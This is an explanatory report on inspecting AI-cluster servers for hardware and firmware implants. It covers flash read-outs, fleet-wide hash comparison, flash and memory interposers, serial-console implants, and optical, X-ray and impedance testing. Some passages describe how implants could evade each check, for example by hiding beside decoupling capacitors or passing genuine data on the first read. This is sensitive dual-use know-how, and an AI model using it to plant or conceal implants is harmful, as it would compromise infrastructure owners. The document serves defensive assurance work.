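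A valid signature also doesn't make the code safe. ESET found that at least six ASUS laptop models had shipped with a backdoor in their firmware that let anyone with physical access bypass the start-up passwords. Until ASUS removed the backdoor in June 2019, a copy from one of those laptops would have matched the official firmware. A copy containing an implant would also match if an attacker had broken into the manufacturer's build system and added the implant before the company signed the file.

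The inspector also has to check that the firmware version is current, because Binarly found that a Supermicro BMC running the latest firmware would accept a genuine older version. But the inspector can't realistically reject every version with a serious flaw. Among the 80,000 UEFI images that Matrosov and Pagani studied, 98% of the firmware released in 2025 had at least one high-severity vulnerability.

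**A copy from a first unit** includes the whole chip, so it fills the gaps in the manufacturer's file. But like a golden board from the same delivery, it may already contain the implant, and it goes out of date. In the NIST guide, Eclypsium's scanner records a baseline the first time it examines a device and reports later deviations, such as a changed firmware version. Boyens and colleagues note that routine work, such as replacing a broken part, also makes a later check fail, and an administrator may then create a new baseline. If an implant arrived with the repair or update, the new baseline would make it look normal. An inspector can reduce this risk by checking the changed regions against the manufacturer's file before accepting them.

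The NIST tools mostly rely on data that the device stores or reports about itself, so they cannot replace an external copy. The guide also describes its evaluation as neither a comprehensive test nor a red-team exercise, in which testers play the attacker. The evaluation shows that the checks can work together, but gives little indication of how often they would catch a skilled attacker or raise a false alarm.

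**A reproducible build** reduces the need to trust the manufacturer's computers, because anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets exactly the same file. If several independent groups do so and their hashes match, an attacker would have had to corrupt the source code, the shared tools or every group's computers to tamper with the file.

Comparing the copy with a reproducible build works only where the source code is available. OpenBMC's is public, but a server manufacturer may add private code to it. Most host firmware is closed, and so is Intel's Management Engine, whose region occupies three quarters of the Emmitsburg chip. A reproducible build also contains any flaws in the source, such as the one in EDK II.

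### Using the fleet as its own reference

The owner of a large cluster can also compare the servers with one another. The owner groups them by model and firmware version, hashes every fixed region and module, and counts how often each hash occurs. If an attacker made the same change to a module on three of 10,000 servers, the normal hash would appear 9,997 times and the altered one three times. This method needs no help from the manufacturer and works even for regions that have no published reference. Settings can be compared the same way, and a value found on only three servers is worth investigating.

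The comparison cannot detect an implant that is on every server, because all the hashes agree. It can reveal an implant that is on most of them. If 6,000 of the 10,000 servers had it, the owner would see two groups of hashes where there should be one. The larger group may not be the genuine one. To find out which is, the owner can check both against the manufacturer's file, or against servers that came from a different factory or supplier.

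The method can also fail if each chip encrypts its firmware with its own key, because every copy will be different even when the code is the same.

ESET tried a much larger version of this idea on ordinary computers. Over two years, its scanner encountered six billion UEFI executables, of which more than 2.5 million were unique. The company built a machine-learning system that compares each new file with its nearest neighbours in the collection and gives it a similarity score from zero to one. Analysts look at the lowest scores first. In a test, the system gave a score of 0 to LoJax, the first UEFI rootkit found in real use, which was not in the collection.

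That result is encouraging, but LoJax was an unusual file. A similarity score could miss a six-byte change to a common module, because the changed module would probably still look very similar to the original. Exact hashes would catch the change, so they are the better choice when the owner knows what firmware each server should have.

ESET's figures also give some idea of the number of false alarms. The system could reduce analysts' work by up to 90% compared with examining every file, but for 2.5 million files that would still leave at least 250,000 to examine. When ESET announced the work in 2019, the system had found the ASUS backdoor and other unwanted components, but no new UEFI malware.

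A cluster should do much better, because it has only a few server models and the owner controls the updates. The number of false alarms depends on how many innocent differences the inspector's rules fail to explain. In a check of 10,000 servers, there will be ten investigations if one server in 1,000 has such a difference, but 500 if one in 20 does, and analysts may then start to dismiss them without looking. Published rates for server fleets are scarce, so it makes sense for an owner to measure the rate on a few hundred machines before copying the rest.

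## Which implants does a clean flash copy miss?

A flash copy shows what the chip stores, which may differ from what the BMC or the main processor receives when the server starts. Every region of the copy can match the golden image even if an implant changes data on its way across the board or acts on another part of the machine.

Researchers have built several such implants, and investigators found one in a counterfeit network switch. Others exist only as arguments.

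### A part in the line between the flash and the BMC

In the 2018 talk *Modchips of the State*, Trammell Hudson demonstrated an implant that alters BMC firmware in transit. The implant replaces a small resistor on the line that carries data from the flash chip to the BMC. When the BMC starts up and reads the writable area, the implant fills some of the blank space with its own version of the network settings file, which this BMC runs as a program. Hudson's version only printed a message to prove that the code had run.

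An external programmer still reads the correct contents because the implant never writes to the flash chip and activates only when the passing data matches the pattern of a BMC starting up. A programmer reads the chip in a different order, so it doesn't trigger the implant.

Monitoring a real start-up doesn't necessarily help either. A logic analyser, which records the signals on a wire, would record correct data if attached beside the flash chip, because the implant alters the data between the flash chip and the BMC. The inspector would have to attach it to the BMC's own pins, which is much harder because the BMC is a BGA, with its solder joints hidden underneath.

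Some high-security sites replace their flash chips with chips they have programmed themselves. This removes altered firmware, but Hudson's implant is outside the flash chip, so it would remain on the board and could alter the new chip's data too. It might stop working if the new firmware had a very different layout. According to a comment under *Making sense of the Supermicro motherboard attack*, a post on the University of Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, an update would normally erase malicious firmware installed at the factory, but an implant on the flash lines would survive unless the software it modifies changed drastically.

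Hudson's implant was far from ready for use. It worked about half the time with an emulated BMC. Hudson first estimated that it worked on one boot in eight on real hardware, then corrected this to about one in 80. At that rate, a BMC that restarted once a month would run the implant's code about once every seven years. The device was also too big to pass for a resistor. Hudson thinks ordinary engineering could solve both problems, which is plausible for a well-funded agency, but Hudson didn't demonstrate a version that solved either one.

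An unreliable implant is also hard to detect while it is operating. If an implant works one time in 80, an inspector who recorded the signals at the BMC's pins during ten start-ups would have about a 12% chance of catching it. Reaching 95% would take almost 240 start-ups. A reliable implant would be more useful to an attacker but would show up in the first recording.

The most practical check is to inspect the board, since an X-ray can distinguish a chip from a resistor. An inspector could also compare the flash copy with what the BMC has loaded into its memory. The host can read that memory on ASPEED controllers if their internal bridges are switched on, though malicious code on the BMC might interfere.

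Another possible clue is network traffic to an attacker's server, which Wood thinks is probably the easiest sign of such an implant to detect. In the Cambridge post, Theodore Markettos suggests that a simple implant might only make the BMC fetch its operating system over the network, which a firewall could block. He based this on a preliminary look at Supermicro's firmware and didn't build the implant. A more advanced implant could avoid the BMC's network port by putting code into the host and sending data out with the host's normal traffic. It could also stay silent until the attacker activated it, so a lack of suspicious traffic is weak evidence that a server is clean.

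### Genuine data for the check, altered data for use

Signed boot should stop an implant like Hudson's, because the altered data would no longer match its signature. But some chips read their firmware from flash twice, first to verify it and then to run it. An interposer can pass along the genuine data the first time and substitute other data the second time. Engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

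Wood describes an interposer between the flash and the BMC that a clean flash copy would miss. NCC Group has built tools for the attack, but Wood doesn't name a product the tools worked on or give a success rate.

Hudson and another researcher, Peter Bosch, demonstrated the attack against Boot Guard, Intel's system for verifying the first firmware that a processor runs. Computerworld explains that the processor validated a copy of the firmware but then read some modules from the flash again instead of using that copy. The researchers connected the flash chip to a device that supplied malicious code on the second read, and the processor ran it. They used a clip-on connector inside an open laptop, so the experiment showed that the flaw existed but not that anyone could hide an implant there.

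Counterfeiters have used the same kind of gap in a product they sold. *The Fake Cisco* (Janushkevich, 2020) describes two counterfeit Cisco network switches that the security company F-Secure examined. One had an extra component on the underside of its processor board, wired to a small memory chip that held firmware for the switch's security processor. The security processor read this firmware twice, and the added component changed the data on the second read. As a result, the processor verified genuine code and then ran code that accepted certain invalid signatures.

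A copy of that memory chip would have looked clean because its data was identical to the data in a genuine switch. The main operating software was also genuine, and its hash matched Cisco's. But a bootloader on the main flash chip had eight altered bytes and a block of added code, which revealed the counterfeit. An attacker who uses an interposer may therefore still have to make a change that a read-out can detect, so it is worth copying every chip and comparing every region.

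Janushkevich found the extra component by comparing the boards. The team then recorded the data on the memory chip's wires during start-up and compared the two reads, which differed in two places. This worked because the component shared those wires with the memory chip, so the recording captured the altered data. With an implant in Hudson's position, a recording made beside the flash chip would have shown two identical reads.

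The team also swapped the main flash chips of a counterfeit switch and a genuine one. The genuine switch would not start with the counterfeit's chip. An inspector could similarly test a server that uses signed boot by giving it firmware with a deliberately broken signature. If the server starts anyway, something has defeated the signature check. If it doesn't start, an implant could still be present, because the one in the counterfeit switch bypassed the check only under particular conditions.

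The investigators concluded with reasonable confidence that the switches contained no backdoor. The changes only made the counterfeits pass Cisco's authenticity checks. Even so, the case is stronger evidence than a laboratory demonstration, because the part worked in switches that a company had bought and used without noticing it.

Interposers on the flash lines have also improved since 2018. In *Hello Again*, Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026) built a low-cost one for current laptops. It makes the laptop accept old flash contents, which resets the count of wrong PIN guesses. On one AMD laptop, this cut the maximum time to guess a four-digit Windows PIN from 69 days to 40 hours. The old contents are genuine and encrypted with a key unique to the device, so an inspector couldn't recognise them as malicious.

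Their interposer evidently works far more often than one time in 80, but it is laboratory equipment attached to laptops, not a part hidden in a server. Werling and colleagues also quote an admission in a standard from the chip industry body JEDEC that serial flash "does not offer any protection against HW attacks". Newer flash chips have counters to prevent the replay of old data, but the researchers found flaws in how the chips and processors use them. None of the companies they informed had committed to fixing the underlying faults.

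### A part on the serial console

Hudson also describes a much easier attack through the BMC's serial console, a text connection for engineers. The Supermicro firmware gave anyone connected to its console full control of the BMC without a password. Hudson found the same unprotected console on another large manufacturer's server board. A small part attached to the console's pins could send the same commands as an administrator. It wouldn't have to alter any firmware, so signed boot wouldn't stop it.

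Monta Elkins built an implant of this kind for a Cisco firewall in 2019. The chip cost $2 and the tools less than $200, according to *Adding a Hardware Backdoor to a Networked Computer* (Schneier, 2019). Harrison and colleagues explain that the implant could trigger a password reset and change the firewall's settings to give an attacker remote access.

Elkins thought that most administrators wouldn't notice the chip. But it was five millimetres square and sat in front of the serial port, so an inspector with a golden board for comparison would have a good chance of spotting it. Sophos News' *Soldering spy chips inside firewalls is now a cheap hack, shows researcher* (2019) exaggerates when it calls such chips "impossible to see".

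A flash copy can reveal this implant indirectly, because new passwords and settings usually end up in the writable area, where the inspector can compare them with the owner's records. This works only after the implant has acted, so a copy made on delivery might show nothing. The inspector can also record the console's input line while the server starts and look for commands that nobody typed. Setting a strong password on the console, where possible, makes the attack much harder.

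### A flash chip that returns different data to a programmer

An attacker could also replace the flash chip with one that returns clean firmware to a programmer and malicious firmware to the server. The chip could distinguish the two devices by the order of their reads alone. A programmer normally reads from the first byte to the last, but F-Secure's recordings from the genuine switch show its processor jumping between addresses and reading some several times.

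This threat is mostly theoretical so far. The device that Bosch and Hudson attached to a laptop could return different data for the same address, so the basic behaviour is possible. But there seems to be no public example of a chip that looks like ordinary flash and returns different data to a flash programmer in this way.

F-Secure's second counterfeit switch comes closest to having a chip that gives different data to different readers, though nobody showed that it did. Its makers had redesigned the board and replaced the small memory chip with an unidentified one whose markings they had removed with a laser. The data this chip sent during start-up looked random, apart from a short section at the beginning. The team concluded that the data was encrypted and could not analyse it further.

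Checking the chip's identification code doesn't help, because a forged chip can return the right one. A better test is to record the order in which a clean server reads its flash, repeat those reads on the suspect chip with a programmer, and compare the results with an ordinary copy. This would take custom software, and a sophisticated chip might still recognize the programmer from other clues, such as the timing of the reads.

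Replacing the chip is more useful here than against Hudson's implant, because it removes the malicious part from the server. A laboratory can then X-ray the old chip or open its package, though sometimes a close look is enough. The chip in the counterfeit switch, for example, had no markings and a 16-pin package, while the other switches had an eight-pin part in the same place.

### A part between the processor and its memory

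In 2025 researchers demonstrated interposers that attack a server's working memory. The attacks targeted confidential computing, in which a processor encrypts a program's memory so that even the server's operator can't read it. The processor also produces attestations, which are signed statements to a remote user that the protection is on.

One of these interposers, Battering RAM, is a small circuit board that researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built for less than 50 euros. It broke the protection on both Intel and AMD servers. It can stay inactive at first to avoid detection (SecurityWeek). Later it redirects protected memory addresses to locations the attacker controls, so the attacker can corrupt encrypted data or replay old data (The Hacker News, 2025). It works only with DDR4, an older generation of memory.

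Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extended this kind of attack to servers with the newer DDR5 memory. Their memory interposer cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. It records data without changing it. It covers only one memory channel, while the Intel servers they attacked need at least 16 for confidential computing, so the attacker also has to modify the operating system to send the wanted data through that channel. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, reports that the attack takes three minutes.

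The researchers extracted a key from an Intel server with fully trusted status and used it to forge attestations. They could also pass NVIDIA's attestation for protected GPUs while running the work without protection. The owner of an AI cluster therefore can't rely on a valid attestation to rule out an interposer.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the company's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 as affected. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no fix, because AMD doesn't design this protection to withstand physical attacks.

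A flash copy can't reveal a memory interposer, because the attack doesn't touch the flash. KU Leuven warns that someone with access to the motherboard could carry out its attack "without leaving any trace". That may be true of software records, but a technician who removes the memory modules can see the interposer, which sits between a module and its slot. Most AI accelerators have their memory inside the same package as the GPU, so this kind of interposer can't reach it.

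An inspection can find the interposer only while it is in place. An attacker who has extracted an attestation key can remove the interposer and keep using the key, even on another computer. Users would then have to stop trusting that key. Chuang and colleagues report that some services are starting to accept only processors in known, secure locations.

BadRAM, an earlier attack by the Leuven team, is easier to find with a read-out. heise online's *BadRAM* explains that the attack manipulates the small configuration chip on a memory module. The false data is stored on that chip, so an inspector could find it by copying the chip and comparing the copy with one from a genuine module. Copying only the BIOS and BMC flash would miss it. Intel and AMD have since released software fixes.

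### Which check can find which implant?

In this table, board inspection includes photographs, X-rays and electrical measurements. Chip analysis means laboratory work on a single chip, such as opening its package.

| Implant | Public evidence | Seen by read-out? | Needs board inspection? | Needs chip analysis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified firmware on a genuine flash chip | Found in use | Yes | No | No |
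| False data in a memory module's configuration chip | Built | Yes, if the inspector copies that chip | No | No |
| Part in the flash data line | Built, but unreliable and too large to hide | No | Yes | Only to learn what the part does |
| Part that exploits a check-then-use gap | Found in a counterfeit switch | Not in the chip whose data it alters, but perhaps in others | Yes | Only to learn what the part does |
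| Part on the serial console | Built | Only through changed passwords or settings | Yes | Only to learn what the part does |
| Flash chip that deceives a programmer | Argued; laboratory device shows the basic behaviour | Not by an ordinary read | Yes, and may be enough for a poor forgery | Yes, for a good forgery |
| Interposer on a memory module | Built | No | Yes, with the modules removed | No |
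| Genuine chip altered inside its silicon | Mostly argued | No | Rarely helps | Yes |

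## What do photographs, X-rays and electrical tests of a board reveal?

Photographs show the surface of a board, X-rays show the metal inside it, and electrical tests show whether an added part has changed how current flows. Inspectors can use these methods to look for implants that leave no trace in a flash copy, such as a part on the flash data line. With each method, they have to distinguish tampering from the ordinary differences between clean boards.

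### What the factory has already tested

Factories test boards mainly for manufacturing faults. Before any parts are attached, a scanner photographs the bare board and compares the image with the design file. Jessurun, Dizon-Paradis and colleagues (2022, *FPIC*) trace this automated optical inspection to the 1960s, when factories used it mostly on bare boards and the masks for printing them.

The factory then tests the copper connections with a machine that touches probes to the points the design connects and checks that current flows between them and doesn't leak to anything else. The machine can also charge a connection and measure its capacitance, the amount of charge it holds at a given voltage. Extra copper raises the capacitance, so this measurement might reveal an added branch.

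*The Big Hack Explained* (Mehta, Lu and colleagues, 2020) points out that bare-board tests can't find an implant added during or after assembly. A buyer can't easily repeat these tests, because buyers receive finished boards and rarely have the list of intended connections. A dishonest factory could also change the design file it tests against.

Some factories test the assembled board with a "bed of nails", an array of spring-loaded pins that can touch thousands of points at once and measure the resistance or capacitance at each. This finds missing parts and bad solder joints, but it will miss an implant that doesn't affect any of the tested points. Another common test feeds the board normal inputs and checks the outputs. That test would also miss an implant that stays inactive until triggered.

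### Comparing photographs with a golden board

For an optical comparison, an inspector first removes whatever covers the board, such as heat sinks, cables and plug-in cards, then photographs both sides under the same conditions as the golden board. The light has to come from the same directions, because a shifted shadow can look like an added part, and glare can hide a marking. When Jessurun and colleagues photographed boards for a public collection, they used a two-second delay to stop the camera shaking and a two-second exposure to reduce noise.

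Next, software aligns the new photograph with the golden one. It finds points that should never move, such as screw holes, and shifts, rotates and stretches the new image until those points line up. A large board needs several close-up photographs, which the software stitches together. Mehta and colleagues warn that stitching can leave false details and uneven brightness in the final image.

The software then looks for individual parts. A simple program can delete every green pixel, which removes the board from the image and leaves the parts. A neural network can learn to recognise parts instead, but it needs many labelled examples. Mehta and colleagues trained one that found only capacitors, because they had too few examples of anything else. The software also reads the text on each part. One board in the collection of Jessurun and colleagues has about 1,500 parts and 4,000 pieces of text,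 too many for a person to compare reliably by eye.

Finally, the software flags any part whose type, position, rotation, appearance or text differs from the golden board's by more than a set tolerance, and a person examines it. The inspector can also compare the detected parts with the manufacturer's parts list.

Optical comparison works well for finding visible additions. Investigators found the extra component in the counterfeit Cisco switches by comparing boards. Jessurun and colleagues describe an earlier project in which software found modified fuel-pump circuit boards by comparing them with genuine ones.

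A photograph can't show what is under a part, but structured light imaging may show that the part sits too high. A projector casts a pattern onto the board, and software calculates the height of the surface from how the pattern bends. Mehta and colleagues give a resolution of up to 2.5 micrometres. The method could reveal a coil resting on a hidden chip, unless the attacker had hollowed out the coil to make room.

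### How good is the 99% detection rate?

*Secure Hardware Assurance Using Visual AI and Deep Learning on AOI Imaging* (Weiss, 2025) reports more than 99.3% accuracy in detecting anomalies from factory inspection images, with a false positive rate below 0.5% and a false negative rate below 1%. Weiss works for Cybord.ai, which sells this kind of inspection.

The software uses 20 to 100 reference boards to learn what normal variation looks like. It then finds each part on a new board, traces the outlines of the part and its solder pads, and sorts any differences into types such as missing, added, rotated or "piggybacked" (soldered on top of another part). It takes less than a second per board.

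According to Weiss, the test images for finding the parts show clean boards from production lines, scrap boards from recycling centres after cleaning, and scrap boards still covered in dirt and corrosion. The F1 score combines the share of real parts that the software found with the share of its detections that were correct, and a perfect score is 1.

| Test boards | Share of detections that were correct | Share of real parts found | F1 score |
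|---|---|---|---|
| Clean production boards | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Cleaned scrap boards | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Dirty scrap boards | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

These scores measure how well the software finds ordinary parts, not implants. For the 99.3% figure, Weiss doesn't say how many boards were in the test, how many anomalies they had, or whether anyone had planted implants on them. It is also unclear whether the false positive rate is per board or per part. A rate of 0.5% per part would produce seven or eight false alarms on a board with 1,500 parts.

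The software flagged a wire soldered across a finished board, a chip piggybacked on another chip, and a crystal oscillator that was electrically equivalent but came from the wrong manufacturer. It also found that a part recorded as Panasonic was made by Vishay, because the supplier had mislabelled it. Weiss suggests that the wire could have been meant to create a backdoor, but gives no evidence that it was.

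The part-finding software shrinks each input image to 640 by 640 pixels, which can make small implants hard to detect. If one image covered a board 400 millimetres wide, a 1.5-millimetre implant would be only two or three pixels across, so an inspector would have to divide the board into many smaller images. Images taken at the factory also can't show changes an attacker made after the board left, so someone would have to photograph the board again on delivery to detect interdiction.

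### Looking inside with X-rays

An X-ray image shows how much radiation passes through each point of the board. Solder and thick copper block a lot of it, and plastic blocks very little. X-rays can therefore show what is inside a plastic package, which is how D'Antoine identified the inductor on the Supermicro board.

A flat X-ray images the board from one direction and takes seconds. Parts on both sides of the board and all the copper layers between them overlap in the image. Under a BGA chip, for example, the rows of solder balls overlap with whatever else is there. Tilting the board and taking another image helps separate objects at different depths.

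Computed tomography, a three-dimensional scan, takes X-ray images from many angles and calculates how strongly each tiny cube of the board absorbs the rays. A large flat board is hard to scan this way because at some angles the rays must cross its full width. A variant called laminography keeps the rays at a slant to the board's surface, and Mehta and colleagues consider it better for flat samples.

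A finer three-dimensional X-ray scan takes more time and storage. A scan covering 400 by 400 millimetres to a depth of 20 millimetres would fit a board and its taller parts. If it recorded two bytes for each cube 0.1 millimetres wide, it would fill 6.4 gigabytes but be too coarse to show the thin wires inside many chip packages. With cubes 0.02 millimetres wide, it would fill 800 gigabytes, and the machine would have to scan the board in many more pieces because its detector has a fixed number of pixels. According to Mehta and colleagues, one X-ray scan takes hours. In practice, an inspector would probably take flat images of the whole board and scan only the suspicious areas in three dimensions.

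Metal parts also produce false streaks and shadows in a three-dimensional scan. Jessurun and colleagues conclude that, for this reason, the X-ray methods proposed for analysing bare boards can't be applied to assembled ones. An X-ray of a single part can still be useful, as D'Antoine's was, but X-rays are unlikely to give a clean map of every copper layer in a finished server board.

X-rays could also damage data. Flash memory stores bits as trapped electric charge, and radiation can release some of it. A flat image delivers a small dose, but a long scan of one area delivers much more. It makes sense to copy and hash the flash chips before and after any X-ray, so that an inspector who finds a changed bit can tell whether an attacker or the X-ray machine changed it.

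### Chips hidden under coils and capacitors

The German microelectronics institute IHP tested whether an optical check on delivery would find extra chips carefully hidden under the coils and capacitors of a laptop's main board. IHP's *Threat from Hardware Trojans* (2024) describes the test. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) had commissioned the institute to study tampering at each stage of manufacture.

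The implanted chips were barely noticeable under a microscope and even in an X-ray, because the board has so many metal layers. BSI's *Analysis of Hardware Manipulations in Distributed Manufacturing Processes* shows an X-ray of one of the coils and identifies the implant there as an NXP A1006, a tiny chip that manufacturers normally use to prove that an accessory is genuine.

According to IHP, solder joints and extra copper tracks can reveal an implanted chip. But an attacker can mount a bare chip directly on the board and connect it with aluminium wires, which makes it almost invisible.

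A thin silicon chip is hard to see in an X-ray of a circuit board because the board's copper absorbs far more of the rays. At an X-ray energy of 60 kiloelectronvolts, copper absorbs about 19 times as much as the same thickness of silicon or aluminium. A silicon chip 0.1 millimetres thick blocks less than 1% of the rays, about as much as 5 micrometres of copper. A single copper layer in a circuit board is often 35 micrometres thick, and a server board has many layers. An inspector could subtract a golden board's X-ray from the suspect board's to bring out a faint chip, but small variations in copper, like those between two clean boards, could hide it.

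*Stealth Attacks on PCBs* (2024), a conference paper on the experiments, also describes hiding bare silicon chips in parts of a circuit board and under a BGA package. It concludes that such changes are "extremely hard to detect if done thoroughly". Mehta and colleagues argued in 2020 that visual inspection could potentially detect every type of implant if it combined several imaging methods, but the German results make that look optimistic.

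However, the hidden devices in the conference paper did not work. A working implant needs power, a ground connection and at least one signal, and each connection is something else an inspector could find. "Barely noticeable" is a judgement about images rather than a detection rate. A blind trial, in which inspectors examine a mix of clean and altered boards without knowing which is which, would be better evidence.

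### How an added part changes the power network

Most working implants need electricity, and the easiest source is the board's own power network. This network connects to nearly every active part, so measuring it at a few points can reveal a change elsewhere on the board.

The quantity to measure is impedance, the opposition to alternating current, which varies with frequency. A chip connected between power and ground behaves roughly like a resistor, an inductor and a capacitor in a row. Its impedance is lowest at its resonant frequency:

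f = 1 / (2π√(LC))

Here L is the chip's inductance and C is its capacitance. Adding the chip therefore bends the board's impedance curve near that frequency.

*PDNPulse* (Zhu, Shan and colleagues, 2022) reports an inductance of 21 nanohenries and a capacitance of 0.9 nanofarads for the ATtiny85, a small microcontroller like the one in Elkins's firewall implant. With these values, the formula gives a resonance near 37 MHz. When the researchers connected an ATtiny85 to a simple board, they saw a dent in the curve at about 30 MHz. The two figures agree fairly well, given that the rest of the network also affects the position of the dent.

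Their method has these steps:

1. The inspector chooses a voltage domain, the part of the board that runs from one supply voltage. A computer motherboard can have more than 30.
2. With the board switched off, the inspector touches probes to several points in that domain, avoiding places right next to capacitors.
3. An instrument called a vector network analyser sends weak signals into the board at frequencies from 300 kHz to 3 GHz and measures what comes back. Software converts the result into impedance curves.
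4. The inspector measures the impedance at each point and between each pair of points. For n points this gives n(n + 1)/2 curves, so five points give 15.
5. Software compares the curves with those from genuine boards and flags the board if the difference is too large.

The comparison uses the Fréchet distance. If a person walks along one curve and a dog along the other, both free to change speed but not to turn back, the Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both reach the end. The method compares the whole shape of the curves, so an attacker can't defeat it by adjusting the impedance at one or two frequencies.

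Zhu and colleagues tested seven types of board:

| Board | Number of boards | What was different | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom test board | 4, each with and without the change | An added microcontroller or a 1-ohm resistor | All correct |
| Arduino Due | 5 clean, 5 altered | Three small added circuits | All correct |
| PYNQ-Z1 | 3 clean, 2 altered | Recycled main chip | All correct |
| PYNQ-Z2 | 3 clean, 2 altered | Recycled main chip | Errors with a single threshold |
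| MSI computer motherboard | 4 and 3 | A different transistor, from another production line | All correct |
| Intel network adapter | 3 genuine, 3 counterfeit | Cheaper parts throughout | All correct |
| Arduino Uno | 13 official, 26 from other makers | Parts from other suppliers | All correct |

The network adapter test is particularly relevant to servers. The researchers also plugged each adapter into a motherboard and measured it through the motherboard's power pin. The difference between genuine and counterfeit adapters was smaller this way, but still large enough to tell them apart. An inspector might therefore be able to check a card without putting probes on it.

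These results are promising, but the groups were small, and most of the boards were much simpler than a server board. The motherboard was the most similar, but it had no implant. Both versions of it were legitimate products, one of which the researchers treated as counterfeit. There seems to be no public trial of this method on an AI server board with a working implant.

### Where could an implant hide from an electrical test?

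On the Arduino Due, Zhu and colleagues achieved a classification accuracy of between 62% and 91% with a single measuring point, depending on which one they chose, and 100% with any four of the five points.

An attacker could also put an implant beside a decoupling capacitor. These capacitors keep the supply voltage steady by giving fast currents an easy path to ground. Their impedance is so low that it masks whatever is connected next to them. Zhu and colleagues simulated a microcontroller hidden this way on a network with six capacitors. Measuring at any single point away from the chip was at most 52.3% accurate, barely better than chance. Measuring between two points on either side of the chip worked much better, though accuracy fell to 59.3% when the points were at opposite ends of the network. Accuracy dropped further with twelve capacitors.

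This is a serious problem for AI servers, because their powerful processors need a power supply with very low impedance, so designers surround them with capacitors. More measuring points would help, but each one adds work.

An implant could also avoid the power network. Zhu and colleagues consider a battery impractical because most off-the-shelf ones are more than six millimetres across. They accept that an implant could draw power from a data signal, although they know of no reported case. Hudson's implant replaces a resistor that has only two connections, neither of which goes to the power network. A finished version that used only those connections would have to draw its power from the signal. The impedance test might miss it, but an X-ray could still reveal it.

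### Can a simulation replace the golden board?

In *Parasitic Circus*, Safa, Schaumont and Tajik (2024) tried to do without a trusted physical board by calculating the expected electrical response from the design files and comparing it with measurements of a real board. This would help a buyer who trusts the design but not the factory, if the manufacturer shared the files.

The researchers used one board of their own design, with room for 242 components, and added capacitors to its 1.8-volt network in stages. At each stage, they measured how much of a signal the board reflected at frequencies between 1 MHz and 1 GHz. They scored the difference between measurement and simulation with dynamic time warping, which stretches one curve to fit another before comparing them, so a lower score means a better match.

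| Measured board | Simulation with 5 capacitors | Simulation with 7 capacitors | Simulation with 9 capacitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 capacitors | 21.3 | 715 | 1,211 |
| 7 capacitors | 60.2 | 170 | 1,210 |
| 9 capacitors | 1,331 | 1,263 | 212 |

Most of the real boards matched their own simulations best, but the one with seven capacitors matched the five-capacitor simulation better. If the design called for five capacitors and someone had added two, the altered board would score 60.2 against the design's simulation, where a lower score means a closer match. Clean boards with seven and nine capacitors scored 170 and 212 against their own simulations, so a threshold high enough to pass them would also pass the altered board.

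A separate threshold for each design could solve that problem, since the clean five-capacitor board scored only 21.3. But choosing that threshold would be hard without measuring a clean board, which the simulation was supposed to make unnecessary. The capacitors also had at least 100 times the capacitance of the ATtiny85, so the experiment provides little evidence about detecting a tiny chip.

Much of the difficulty comes from small imperfections that a design file doesn't record. Even with no components on the board, the measured and simulated curves were 17.2 MHz apart, which Safa and colleagues attribute to impurities in the board material. They found that the simulation works only if the inspector knows the approximate unwanted resistance and inductance of each part, which even the suppliers sometimes don't know exactly.

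### Monitoring the inside of the case by radio

Inspectors can also monitor the whole server for changes. *Anti Tamper Radio System Level Tamper Detection for Computing Systems* (2022) describes a system that sends radio signals around the inside of a metal case. An object that enters the case changes how the signals reflect. In tests on rack servers, the system could detect a needle 0.1 millimetres thick once it was 16 millimetres inside, under ideal conditions.

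*Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) combines radio monitoring with a panel whose radio reflections can be changed electronically. A radio monitor could protect a server during shipping or in a data centre, but like any method that compares against a first measurement, it can't reveal an implant that was present before that measurement. Harrison and colleagues are sceptical of recent measurement techniques in general, because they believe most known attacks on boards exploited flaws in design and implementation.

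### Why clean boards set the false-alarm rate

Two clean boards never give exactly the same measurements, so the inspector has to set a threshold above the normal differences. An implant that changes the measurements by less than this threshold will go undetected. Lowering the threshold catches smaller implants but flags more clean boards.

Two of the three clean PYNQ-Z2 boards had main chips made in week 33 of 2020, and the third had one from week 21. The third board differed more from the other two than one of the clean boards did from a board with a recycled chip, so no single threshold could accept all the clean boards and reject the one with the recycled chip.

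The test correctly separated motherboards from two production lines that used different transistors. In a real inspection, both versions would be acceptable, so flagging the difference would be a false alarm. Comparing photographs has the same problem, since manufacturers often approve several suppliers for one part.

One of the five altered Arduino Due boards had a curve unlike those of the other four, but Zhu and colleagues could see nothing different about the board. They suggest that a manufacturing flaw could be mistaken for tampering in this way. Not every repair causes an alarm, however. When they removed and resoldered the main chips on the PYNQ-Z1 boards, the measured differences were between 2.7 and 11.4, far below a threshold of 100.

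An inspector can reduce false alarms by keeping references for each production batch. The 39 Arduino Uno boards fell into four groups, including two batches from one maker that looked identical. With three measuring points and four reference boards from each group, the software reliably assigned every board to the right group. But a batch with implants added at the factory would also form a consistent new group, so the inspector needs to find out why a new batch is different before accepting it.

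Small experiments can't establish a low false-alarm rate. If 13 clean boards produce no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as about 20%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 clean boards with no false alarms. Even a 1% rate would mean 100 false alarms in a cluster of 10,000 servers.

Zhu and colleagues suggest setting the threshold three standard deviations above the average difference between genuine boards. If the differences follow a normal distribution, roughly 14 in 10,000 clean boards will exceed it by chance. But if an inspector tests 30 voltage domains separately on each board and the results are independent, about 400 in 10,000 clean boards will fail at least one test.

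An inspector can remeasure the flagged boards to remove errors caused by a badly placed probe. Real differences between parts will remain, and someone will have to investigate each one with photographs, X-rays or the manufacturer's records.

### Looking at the silicon itself

None of these methods can reliably show whether someone has altered the circuits inside a genuine-looking chip. An ordinary board X-ray shows the outline of the silicon and its connections, but the transistors are far too small to see. To check them, a laboratory has to open the chip and photograph its layers with an electron microscope.

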